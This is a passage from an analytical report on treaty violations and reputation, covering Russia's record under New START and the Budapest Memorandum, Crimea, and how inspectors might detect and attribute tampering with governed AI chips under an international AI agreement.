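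Weaver, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued against accepting Putin's offer. The United States has formally found Russia in violation of nine arms-control agreements or commitments since Putin came to power, and the INF Treaty is first on Weaver's list. But Weaver's first consideration was Russia's violation of New START itself, because without inspections Washington could not tell whether Russia was keeping to the limits. Weaver's larger concern was that the United States would soon need more warheads to deter Russia and China together. Secretary of State Rubio also emphasized New START, saying Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023 "after flouting its terms for years," according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia violated nuclear deal for years, new agreement is needed* (2026).

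In 2021 the United States extended the New START limits, which it could verify through inspections. In 2026 it did not take up Russia's offer to keep the same limits without inspections. This is consistent with the idea that a bad record matters mainly when others have to rely on a promise. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) describes some experts who doubted Putin's good faith because of Russia's record, and others who wanted inspections to restart first. But the effect of that record can't be measured by comparing the two decisions, because by 2026 the United States also had a different president, China had many more missiles, and Russia was at war in Europe.

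Supporters of Putin's offer to keep New START's limits for another year mostly accepted that Russia had cheated. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told Congress that it had been worthwhile despite Russian non-compliance because it constrained Russia's forces and gave Washington insight into them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With New START Set to Expire, Experts Foresee a New Era*. She warned that Russia could add warheads to its existing missiles faster than the United States could, and argued that another year of limits would not delay the American response to China. Most experts in a collection of views by Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, favored the extra year. China's disarmament ambassador also urged Washington to respond positively to Putin, although China had an obvious interest in limits on other countries' forces.

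Weaver and Gottemoeller therefore disagreed mainly about whether limits served American interests, and much less about whether Russia was honest. A better Russian record of compliance would have removed one of Weaver's arguments but not the main one.

Some opponents of arms control use the Russian record against agreements with other countries as well. *Arms Control, Allied Assurance, and Russia's War in Ukraine* (Dodge, Payne and Hochberg, 2026), a collection from a conservative American research institute, includes an essay by Dodge and Hochberg against an AI agreement with China. They predict that China would cheat while the United States complied, and compare this to Soviet conduct under Cold War nuclear agreements. Here one country's violations hurt the case for an agreement with another, which theories of reputation do not predict. However, Dodge and Hochberg also cite China's own record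 on trade agreements, and they may well have opposed an AI agreement anyway, because they think China wants one to catch up.

Nuclear diplomacy had not recovered by December 2026. At their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called this useful but far from sufficient, and urged the nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiated. The day after the meeting, Ryabkov said there were no grounds yet to say that nuclear arms control talks would resume, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

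## Crimea and the Budapest Memorandum

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, four months before the State Department publicly accused it of violating the INF Treaty. The annexation broke the promise to respect Ukraine's borders that Russia, the United States and Britain had made twenty years earlier, when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its soil. Unlike the missile program, this violation happened in front of journalists, and President Putin admitted within weeks that Russian troops had been involved.

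### The promises of 1994

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 strategic bombers (Cruise, 2026, *The Budapest Memorandum*). This was the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate the memorandum, doubts that Ukraine could have kept the weapons. He said in an interview that most of the infrastructure for maintaining them was in Russia and that Ukraine would probably have lost its ties with the West if it had kept them (Averre, 2026, *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin*).

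Ukraine wanted firm security guarantees in return. Western governments had already refused such guarantees to Poland and Hungary, and a diplomat quoted in WISE International's *NPT and East Europe* feared that giving them to Ukraine would look like yielding to nuclear blackmail.

The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994), which the four countries signed in Budapest on December 5, has six short paragraphs. In it, the three powers reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, would not threaten or use force against it, and would not use economic pressure to make it serve their interests. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies, and to ask the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear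 weapons. All four countries agreed to consult if a question arose about these commitments.

The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Pifer recalls that the Ukrainians asked what Washington would do if Russia violated it, and that the Americans said they would not send the 82nd Airborne, an army division, but would "do things." The two governments never agreed on what those things would be.

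### A treaty or a political promise

Lawyers disagree about whether the memorandum is a binding treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a document's title does not decide this. The four leaders signed it in three equally valid language versions, it took effect on signature, and the paragraph on force uses the word "obligation." But the text mostly repeats existing commitments and has no procedure for settling disputes, and the US government never submitted it to the Senate.

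Belarus received a nearly identical memorandum in 1994. In 2013, the year before Russia annexed Crimea, Belarus complained that American sanctions violated the memorandum's paragraph on economic pressure. The US embassy in Minsk replied that the memorandum was not legally binding.

Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations in October 2014, seven months after losing Crimea. Registration lets a country invoke a treaty before UN bodies, but it cannot turn a political promise into a treaty.

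The English text offers "assurances," while the Russian and Ukrainian texts use the word for "guarantees." Pifer had instructions to get both delegations to state on the record that they understood the word to mean "assurances," because the Americans wanted to avoid implying a military commitment.

The legal dispute over the Budapest Memorandum makes little difference to Russia's guilt, because the UN Charter already forbade Russia to seize Crimea and Russia had recognized Ukraine's borders in a 1997 friendship treaty. But Russia broke several commitments at once, and other governments rarely said which one had upset them, so the damage to its reputation from any one violation is harder to measure.

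### The denial and the admission

In late February 2014, after protests drove President Viktor Yanukovych out of Kyiv, armed men in unmarked uniforms took over official buildings in Crimea and surrounded Ukrainian bases. On March 4 Putin called them "local self-defense forces," as GBH's *Putin says those aren't Russian forces in Crimea* (2014) reported. He said anyone could buy Russian uniforms in shops, according to Time, and that Moscow had no intention of annexing Crimea, according to Al Arabiya's *Putin speaks tough on Ukraine* (2014).

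Journalists in Crimea could see that this was untrue. The Moscow Times' *Putin says reserves right to use force in Ukraine* (2014) reported that many of the armed men served in Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Other journalists photographed military trucks with Russian license plates.

Russia had a partial cover story. The agreement under which it kept its fleet at Sevastopol allowed up to 25,000 Russian troops in Crimea, so their presence alone did not prove a violation. As with the Krasnoyarsk radar, a permitted activity helped to disguise a prohibited one. But the agreement did not give those troops the right to besiege Ukrainian bases.

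Crimea held a referendum on joining Russia on March 16, and Putin announced the annexation two days later. In a televised question-and-answer session on April 17, he acknowledged that Russian servicemen had backed the self-defense forces. In a documentary the next year, he described giving the order in late February to take Crimea.

Few Western governments had believed the denial, but Russia needed it for only two weeks. During that time, any government that wanted to avoid a confrontation could say that the facts were unclear. Unlike Shevardnadze, who in 1989 admitted to a mistake that his government was correcting, Putin took credit for a success and kept the territory, so his admission gave other governments no reason to expect better behavior.

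Russia's denials about eastern Ukraine lasted longer than its denials about Crimea. When Ukraine captured Russian paratroopers there in August 2014, Moscow said they had crossed the border by accident. In December 2015 Putin conceded that Russia had people in the region carrying out certain military tasks, but he still denied sending regular troops.

### Russia's legal defense

Putin also argued on March 4 that the memorandum no longer applied. According to Euromaidan Press' *Key issues of Putin's Press Conference on Tuesday, March 4* (2014), he said that if the change of power in Kyiv was a revolution, it had created a new state with which Russia had signed no agreements. At the same time, he claimed a right to use force because Yanukovych had asked for help in writing. In his speech on the annexation, *Address by President of the Russian Federation* (Putin, 2014), he added that the referendum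 had complied with international norms and cited Kosovo's separation from Serbia as a precedent.

These arguments contradict one another. Yanukovych's request could matter only if he was still president of the old Ukraine, while the memorandum could lapse only if the old Ukraine no longer existed. A new state would also have had no basing agreement with Russia, so the fleet would have had no legal basis for being there. In any case, a revolution does not normally cancel a country's treaties.

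Lavrov tried a simpler defense in 2016, saying that the memorandum's only obligation was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, although its first three paragraphs plainly contain other obligations.

Morse and Pratt's experiments suggest why a government might still offer such excuses. Pleas of special circumstances reduced people's willingness to punish a violator more than denials did. Russia's various arguments could also appeal to different governments, such as those that disliked revolutions and those that resented the West's policy on Kosovo.

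### Western sanctions and a new pipeline

The first Western penalties were mild. On March 17 the United States and the European Union imposed travel bans and asset freezes on a few dozen people. A week later the other members of the G8, a group of major economies, suspended Russia and canceled the summit it was due to host in Sochi.

Heavier sanctions followed in July 2014, as the war in eastern Ukraine grew. They limited Russian state banks' access to Western capital and restricted sales of weapons and oil technology. The EU adopted its version two weeks after a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. The heaviest sanctions were therefore a response to more than the seizure of Crimea. In 2015 the EU tied their removal to a ceasefire agreement for the east, which makes them linkage penalties rather than a measure of its trust in Russia.

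The Nord Stream 2 pipeline is better evidence about trust. In September 2015, less than eighteen months after the annexation, Russia's state gas company Gazprom signed an agreement with five large Western European energy companies to build the pipeline, which would carry up to 55 billion cubic meters of gas a year under the Baltic Sea to Germany. The companies were relying on Russia to be a dependable supplier for decades, and the German government defended the project as a commercial matter.

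This fits Downs and Jones's idea that a state can have a bad reputation in one field and a good one in another. Moscow had sold gas to West Germany throughout the later Cold War, and it needed the income.

Poland and other countries in Eastern Europe objected to the pipeline, partly because it would let Russia cut off gas to Ukraine without cutting off Germany. These countries would suffer most from another broken promise, so their caution looks more like a reputational reaction than the sanctions do. But Poland had also opposed the first Nord Stream pipeline, years before Russia annexed Crimea.

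### Votes and purchases outside the West

On March 27, 2014, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity, declared the Crimean referendum invalid and cited the Budapest Memorandum. The vote was 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, including China's. Of the six swing states that Fontaine and McKinley list, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey voted in favor, while Brazil, India and South Africa abstained.

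Many of these countries then made large deals with Russia:

- In May 2014 China agreed to buy Russian gas for thirty years, in a contract worth about $400 billion. In 2015 it ordered 24 Su-35 fighter jets.
- In 2018 India ordered S-400 air-defense systems for more than $5 billion, despite the risk of American sanctions.
- Turkey, a NATO member that had voted for the resolution, bought the S-400 in 2017.
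- Saudi Arabia, which had also voted for it, reached an agreement with Russia in late 2016 to limit oil production. The deal depended on Russia cutting its output as promised.

Many analysts suspected that China used Russia's isolation to get a lower gas price. If so, Russia got worse terms because it had fewer potential customers, not because China doubted that Russia would keep its commitments.

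Kazakhstan had more reason than most countries to worry, because it had received a matching memorandum in 1994 and has a long border with Russia and a large Russian minority. Yet in May 2014 it signed the treaty founding the Eurasian Economic Union with Russia and Belarus. It insisted on keeping political institutions such as a common parliament out of the treaty, although it had resisted them before Crimea too. Its geography may also have left it little choice but to join.

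### The same promise, broken twice

In February 2022 Russia broke the same paragraphs of the memorandum, this time with a full-scale invasion. Because the promise was the same, comparing 2014 with 2022 gives some idea of how much of the reaction came from the broken promise and how much from the war.

| | After Crimea | From February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly vote | 100 for, 11 against, 58 abstaining | 141 for, 5 against, 35 abstaining |
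| Western financial measures | Limits on state banks' access to capital | About $300 billion in central bank reserves frozen |
| Nord Stream 2 | Companies agreed to build it | Germany halted its approval two days before the invasion, after Russia recognized two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent |
| NATO | Four battalions sent to Poland and the Baltic states | Finland and Sweden joined |
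| India | Ordered air-defense systems | Greatly increased its purchases of Russian oil |

Governments reacted far more strongly to Russia's second violation than to its first. Most of the difference probably came from the scale of the killing and from fear that Russia might attack other countries. If governments had mainly been reacting to evidence that Russia broke its promises, the first violation should have mattered more, because it was the bigger surprise. Germany's decision on the pipeline came before the invasion, but Russian troops were already massed on Ukraine's border.

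Some of the difference could still be reputational. In 2014 governments could treat Crimea as a special case because of its history, but the 2022 invasion made that much harder. Yet India and China increased their trade with Russia afterward, which suggests that they considered it reliable enough to deal with, at least when oil was cheap. Russian arms exports did fall sharply, but Russia needed the weapons itself and buyers faced possible American sanctions.

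The response to Crimea is therefore the better guide to how much a broken promise alone damages a state's reputation, though even that response included anger over the seizure of territory.

### Ukraine's demands since 2014

Ukraine used the memorandum's consultation clause almost at once. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Joint statement by Foreign Ministers of UK, US and Ukraine* (2014) records that Ukraine's foreign minister met his British and American counterparts in Paris on March 5, 2014. Lavrov declined to attend.

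Ukraine still made agreements with Russia after the violation. Under military pressure, it accepted ceasefires negotiated in Minsk in September 2014 and February 2015, but neither ended the fighting. On February 19, 2022, five days before Russia's full-scale invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that if a last request for consultations failed, Ukraine would have the right to doubt everything it had agreed to in 1994.

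After that, Ukraine asked for more precise terms. In talks in Istanbul in the spring of 2022, it offered to stay neutral if a group of guarantor states promised to consult within three days of an attack and then provide military help. The memorandum had set no deadline for consultations and promised no help afterward. Russia, a proposed guarantor, wanted the group to act only if all its members agreed, which would have given Russia a veto over the response to an attack of its own.

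In July 2022, Ukraine refused to sign a grain export deal directly with Russia, so the two countries signed matching documents with Turkey and the United Nations instead. This let Ukraine avoid making promises to Russia, though it still needed Russia to hold its fire. Russia left the deal a year later.

In December 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry cited the memorandum when it declared that Ukraine would accept no substitute for NATO membership. But by late 2026 Ukraine was negotiating over substitutes, under American pressure to make peace by January, according to UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026).

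On November 19 the American envoy Jared Kushner said Russia appeared willing to accept guarantees for Ukraine similar to NATO's (Daily Sabah, *US says Russia open to NATO-style security guarantees for Ukraine*, 2026). Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, each ally must help a member under attack but decides for itself what help to give. Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, answered that any "quasi-membership" of NATO was unacceptable (DeCamp, *Kushner Doubles Down on Push for NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine*, 2026).

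Zelensky asked how the United States and Europe would respond to a new attack, according to Euronews' *Zelenskyy asks US to clarify Article 5-like guarantee* (2026). He also wanted foreign troops in Ukraine, which Moscow rejected. The Ukrainian magazine Focus quoted analysts who warned of a second Budapest Memorandum. The Serbian newspaper Politika reported that the United States had ruled out sending troops or opening bases.

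Leonid Kuchma, who signed the memorandum as Ukraine's president, told Averre that a new agreement must specify "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances." Focus reported in December that Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, has repeatedly argued that treaties with Russia are worthless because Russia constantly breaks them.

Ukraine's demands are the clearest reputational cost in the Soviet and Russian cases, and they match the statistical finding that past violators face harder terms. If Ukraine were certain that Russia would keep its promises, it would have little need for foreign troops. But after years of war, Ukraine would surely want the same protection even without the 1994 memorandum. Much of the burden would also fall on the countries asked to defend Ukraine, and Russia can still refuse terms it dislikes.

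The 1994 text was weak partly because the people who agreed to it trusted Yeltsin, although its commitments had to outlast his presidency. Pifer says the negotiators never discussed a response to violations in detail because they were dealing with Yeltsin, who accepted Ukraine's right to exist within its borders. Kuchma says he had no doubts about Yeltsin either and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Putin.

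### The United States and Britain as guarantors

The United States and Britain kept their narrow promises. They respected Ukraine's borders and met for consultations, and they had to go to the Security Council only over nuclear attacks or threats. But the text Ukraine signed called these promises guarantees, and many Ukrainians expected more. Both countries could lose reputation without breaking the agreement under Kelley's definition, which compares what a state does with what its audience thinks it ought to do.

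Kuchma's comments suggest that the Western powers lost credibility. He recalls that in 1994 he considered them "paragons of international credibility," but he now doubts that anyone can say whether Article 5 would work even within NATO. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026), Bill Clinton, who signed for the United States, wrote on the memorandum's anniversary in 2026 that Ukraine had every right to expect the other signatories to honor their commitments.

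Ukraine now wants protection against American unreliability as well as Russian aggression. The Ukrainian outlet DSnews reports that Zelensky has asked for legal obligations that last for decades and do not depend on his relations with one president. Zoria (2026), in *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*, reports that the Trump administration would consider putting a guarantee to Congress, but that Kyiv had not yet seen any written commitment. DSnews also reported that Trump declined to describe the guarantees before a peace deal.

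The memorandum is only one source of this distrust. The United States briefly stopped military aid and intelligence sharing in March 2025, which gave Ukraine a more recent reason to want firm commitments. Ukraine still seeks an American guarantee because few other countries could do as much to deter Russia. Narang and LeVeck found that states make a similar trade-off in alliances, accepting a less reliable partner in return for its strength.

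## What public evidence of chip tampering would consist of

Anyone with a camera could photograph the Russian soldiers in Crimea, but tampering with an AI chip would happen inside a guarded building. Outsiders would have to judge it from traces that inspectors found later, and most of those traces would have more than one possible explanation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a basic inspection that governments could start immediately. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to check that declared chips stayed in place. In a more advanced version, each chip would prove its location, for example by how quickly it responded to servers in different parts of the world.

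### Four warning signs

Inspectors would presumably keep a register of each chip's identity, location and seal, and look for anything that did not match it. The simplest sign of tampering would be a broken seal, or one that differed from the photograph inspectors took when they applied it. They might also find an empty slot or a chip with the wrong serial number.

In an identity check, the chip uses a secret key to sign a reply to the inspectors' message. A chip that can't produce a valid signature may have broken down, lost its key or taken another chip's place, and the check alone does not show which. If the chip erases its key when it senses an attack, as in the design by Petrie and colleagues, a chip with a faulty sensor would fail the check in the same way as one that somebody had tried to open.

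Inspectors could also compare the owner's records with independent measurements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes external devices that would measure power use or intercept data passing between chips. If the owner declared six weeks of light work but the data center drew enough power for a large training run, the records may omit some of what the chips did.

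| Sign | Innocent explanations | What would suggest a government was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Broken seal | Rough shipping, heat, a bad batch of seals, a careless repair | The same unusual damage at sites run by different companies |
| Missing or substituted chip | An unrecorded replacement, a counting mistake | The chip turns up in a military or state laboratory |
| Failed identity check | Faulty hardware, a botched update, a sensor that misfired | Failures begin after officials took the chips away |
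| Records that do not match | Clerical errors, badly calibrated meters, abandoned training runs | Officials ordered staff to change the records |

Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. If responses using the same key came from two places at once, somebody had almost certainly copied the key, though inspectors would still not know who.

### Company, smuggler or government

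A company might remove the limits from its chips to get ahead of competitors, and a smuggler might steal chips to sell them. Either could leave the same evidence as tampering by a government.

The skill involved would be a clue that a state was responsible, but a well-funded company might also be able to open the less secure early enclosures. Where the chips ended up would be a better clue, though a ministry with stolen chips in its data center could claim that it bought them from a dealer without knowing where they came from.

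The government's behavior after the discovery may be more informative. If a company had acted alone, its government would have good reason to let inspectors interview the engineers, and perhaps to prosecute them. A refusal would look suspicious, although governments also keep foreigners out of data centers to protect legitimate secrets. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

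Negotiators could make each government answerable for every governed chip on its territory, whoever owned it, much as the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for private spacecraft. Inspectors could then report a breach without finding out who ordered it. Other governments would probably still want to know, because a state that failed to supervise a company poses a different risk from one that cheated on purpose.

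### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 sealed chips and inspectors check them all. The check wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the untouched chips and correctly flags 50 chips that someone opened.

The inspectors would get about 1,000 false alarms and 50 real ones. The share of alarms that were real would be

50 / (1,000 + 50) ≈ 4.8%.

Because almost all the chips are untouched, more than 95 percent of the alarms would be false, even though the check correctly clears 99.9 percent of untouched chips.

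In practice, inspectors would check a sample. If they picked 10,000 of these chips at random, they could expect about ten false alarms and would have only about a 40 percent chance of finding any of the 50 tampered ones. A single broken seal from that sample would be very weak evidence of tampering.

A seal damaged by accident could still make a striking photograph. A hostile government that wanted to make a false accusation would have about 1,000 genuine pictures of damaged seals to choose from. The accused government could point out in its defense that nearly all such alarms are false, which would be true even if it was guilty.

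### What would be more convincing

The inspectors could check the flagged chips again by a different method, such as taking them apart in a laboratory. Suppose this second check also has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and catches 90 percent of the real cases. If its errors are independent of the first check's, about one false alarm would remain alongside 45 real cases.

| Evidence against a chip | False alarms | Real cases | Share that are real |
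|---|---|---|---|
| It failed one check | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| It also failed an unrelated second check | 1 | 45 | 98% |
| It also failed a second check that repeats half of the first one's mistakes | About 500 | 45 | 8% |

Looking at the same seal twice would not help much, as the last row shows, because if the glue came from a bad batch, the seal would look just as broken the second time. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including features on the chips, outside devices, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Because of that independence, a fault in one is unlikely to cause a false alarm in another.

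A pattern of alarms could also be persuasive. Suppose the million chips are spread across 200 data centers, with 5,000 chips and about five expected false alarms in each. If the 50 real cases were all in one center, it would have about 55 alarms, which would practically never happen by chance. The operator could still blame a rough delivery or faulty seals, so inspectors would need to check whether other centers that received the same shipment had the same problem. If the 50 chips were spread evenly over all 200 centers, there would be no visible pattern.

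Fifty chips would not be enough to train a leading AI model, but a government might open that many for practice. A violation large enough to matter militarily would probably involve thousands of chips, and would be easier to prove. If a single check detected 5,000 real cases instead of 50, about 83 percent of its alarms would be real.

None of this would show who was responsible. For that, inspectors would probably need documents or witnesses, such as a written order, a budget for the work, or an engineer willing to describe it. Documents can be forged and witnesses can lie, but if a leaked order listed serial numbers and inspectors then found damage on exactly those chips, the accused government would struggle to explain both away.

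### Why an accuser may stay silent

Evidence that identifies the government responsible is also what another government is most likely to keep secret. Inspectors could publish their photographs freely, but publishing an intercepted order to open the chips might reveal whose communications a rival could read. The United States had a similar problem with Russia's 9M729 missile.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019), a study of nuclear intelligence, found that governments often want to reveal other states' violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. When the International Atomic Energy Agency got better at protecting secrets, governments shared more intelligence with it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. A chip inspectorate could receive secret evidence in the same way. But it would then have to ask the public to trust evidence they could not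 see, and the governments supplying it would have some influence over what the inspectorate investigated.

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an earlier article by the same two political scientists, gives another reason for silence. Publicizing violations can weaken rules by showing how often states break them. A government that had assumed nearly everyone complied may conclude that breaking the rules would not hurt its reputation much. Publicity can also alarm the violator's neighbors, which may then break the rules to protect themselves.

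Their model has a state that breaks the rules, an enforcer that finds out, and a third state that knows only what the enforcer reveals. The enforcer publicizes the violation if publicity would make the violator stop, or if the third state would keep complying anyway. It hides the violation if the violator would continue and the news would lead the third state to cheat too.

Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 cases in which the United States had private information about a secret nuclear weapons program. The US government hid what it knew in five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In each, American officials thought the program was practically impossible to stop and feared that other countries would respond by starting their own. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost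 as dangerous as possession itself." In the other eight cases, which included Libya, Taiwan and Brazil, at least one of these two conditions was missing, and the government shared its information.

All 13 cases fit the theory, which is impressive, but a little less so because Carnegie and Carson count quiet warnings to other governments and authorized leaks as publicity. Some of the eight publicized cases therefore involved much less exposure than an inspectors' report would. Carnegie and Carson also concede that the US had other reasons to hide Pakistan's program. Alliances do not explain the overall pattern, though, because the US hid the programs of two non-allies, Iraq and India, and revealed that of an ally, South Korea.

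An agreement on chips could easily meet the conditions under which governments hide violations they detect. Carnegie and Carson suggest that new rules may be the most fragile. Chip tampering would also threaten other countries directly, and exposing it could not undo the training of a powerful model. A government might therefore publicize small violations that it thought it could stop and hide a large one that it couldn't. In the condition for compliance, this would lower q for the violations that mattered most. Governments would be less tempted to hide violations of an agreement between only the United States and China, since there would be no other members to discourage.

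If members know that an enforcer sometimes hides violations, they may suspect cheating even when there is none. Carnegie and Carson think an international organization would find it harder to hide violations, because many states take part in its work and its conclusions are usually more public. The parties to a chip agreement could go further and require their inspectors to publish every confirmed finding.

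### Four contested exposures

Nobody has yet exposed a state for breaking an agreement on chips, but governments have faced accusations over secretly altered equipment and accusations based on faint technical signals.

| Exposure | Main public evidence | Response | Treaty obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US interception of network equipment, 2014 | Leaked internal document and photograph | No detailed denial | None on tampering with exports |
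| CIA and German control of Crypto AG, 2020 | Leaked internal histories | Officials did not dispute the documents | None on selling rigged cipher machines |
| Alleged backdoors in Nvidia chips, 2025 | None | Denial | None |
| Alleged Chinese nuclear test, 2026 | A weak seismic signal | Denial | A test ban that China has signed but that is not in force |

In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal document of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in his book *No Place to Hide*. The document, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, described how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign customers, installed surveillance devices, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. An accompanying photograph showed workers opening a box with the logo of Cisco, an American manufacturer.

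Buyers and sellers took precautions. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later shipped equipment for some sensitive customers to unrelated addresses to make it harder to intercept. Reuters reported in 2015 that China's central government had removed every Cisco product from its approved purchasing list, which had included 60 in 2012. In June 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with the American telephone company Verizon. These reactions resemble reputational costs because they look more like distrust than punishment. But they fell mainly on companies, and they followed a year of other revelations about American surveillance, including of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. China also wanted to buy more from its own suppliers.

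The Crypto AG case shows how long technical suspicions can remain unsettled. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines to read customers' messages. Iran had arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992, and The Baltimore Sun had reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines, which the company denied. Some customers left, but others, including Iran, kept buying.

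The CIA's internal history of the operation settled the question. By then Germany had left the business more than 25 years earlier, and the CIA had sold its stake. As with the Soviet biological weapons program, conclusive public proof came too late to show how other governments would have reacted while the operation was running. Customers could have complained that the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassies' official correspondence, but the operation broke no agreement about the machines.

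The Nvidia dispute bears most directly on AI chips but has the least evidence. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already knew how to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors. The regulator published no technical evidence of any, and China had a commercial reason to discourage its companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

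A governed AI chip would need features that let it prove its location or block forbidden uses. A government that did not trust the chip's makers could call these features backdoors, and if inspectors caught it opening chips, it could say it had been checking them for security.

### The alleged test at Lop Nur

The American charge against China in 2026 is the only one of the four that involved a treaty obligation. In the speech to the Conference on Disarmament in which he quoted Iklé, DiNanno said that China had carried out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and hidden it by "decoupling," which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock waves. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban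 Treaty. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

American officials had kept the information secret for years. PBS's *U.S. restarts nuclear diplomacy with Iran amid escalating threats* reports that former senior officials said they had long known of the test, and that the government declassified the information the day after New START expired. The timing made it easier for skeptics to see the accusation as political.

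The public evidence for China's alleged secret nuclear test in 2020 was a magnitude 2.75 event recorded at Makanchi, a seismic station in Kazakhstan. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Independent experts were less sure. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, agreed that the shape of the signal was consistent with an explosion, but could neither confirm nor refute the charge because the signal was weak, it came from only one good station, and earthquakes can produce similar patterns. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* did not settle the matter either.

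On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring network, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Five days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which a Chinese ambassador used that statement to rebut the American charge. On February 17, the CTBTO said the network had in fact detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that it could not confidently say what caused them. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller.

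The two statements are compatible, because a test could have taken place without being identified. But an accused government will quote the statement that helps it more. Chip inspectors would therefore need to say from the start how large a violation their methods could have missed.

More sensitive methods would not necessarily have settled the dispute. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the network's data for weaker signals by comparing them with recordings of past events. In a region several hundred kilometers across, the search found 30 events over three days, 12 of them on June 22. Kitov thinks, based on their timing, that most came from mining and other industry, but analysts had not yet checked the automatic detections. If those three days were typical, the region would have more than 3,000 events like these a year, and an accuser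 would have to show why one of them was different. Chip inspectors using very sensitive checks would face much the same difficulty.

An on-site inspection might have helped, but the treaty allows one only after it enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it, including the United States and China. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, add that the alleged test has become harder to verify as years have passed. They also expected the Non-Aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, to refuse to criticize China based on American claims, which fits the experiments on how the accuser's identity affects belief.

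The dispute was still open in the fall of 2026. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cited a September Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration was quietly talking to China about its nuclear arsenal amid doubts about its compliance with the test ban. On September 30 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). A week later CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cited a CNN report that the two governments had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, at China's suggestion. Such visits might make future accusations easier to check, but they probably wouldn't show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

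## What exposure would cost in allies, partners and negotiations

The four Soviet and Russian cases ended very differently, and better evidence did not reliably lead to a better outcome.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | Biological weapons | 9M729 missile | Crimea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | Strong on location and direction, weaker on purpose | Weak until 1992, while the best evidence stayed secret | Partial, with few details before late 2018 | Overwhelming within days |
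| Accuser | United States, including many supporters of arms control | United States in public, joined by Britain in private | United States, joined by all NATO allies after four years | Ukraine, Western governments and journalists |
| Denial | "It tracks objects in space" | Tainted meat, then "We have no biological weapons" | No such missile, then too short a range | "Local self-defense forces" |
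| Time from public accusation to admission | Six years | About twelve years | No admission after twelve years | About six weeks, for the troops only |
| Agreements lost or delayed | START, at most delayed | None known | INF Treaty | Seat in the G8 |
| Agreements kept or made | INF Treaty, ABM Treaty | START, Chemical Weapons Convention | New START, extended in 2021 | New START, large energy and arms deals |
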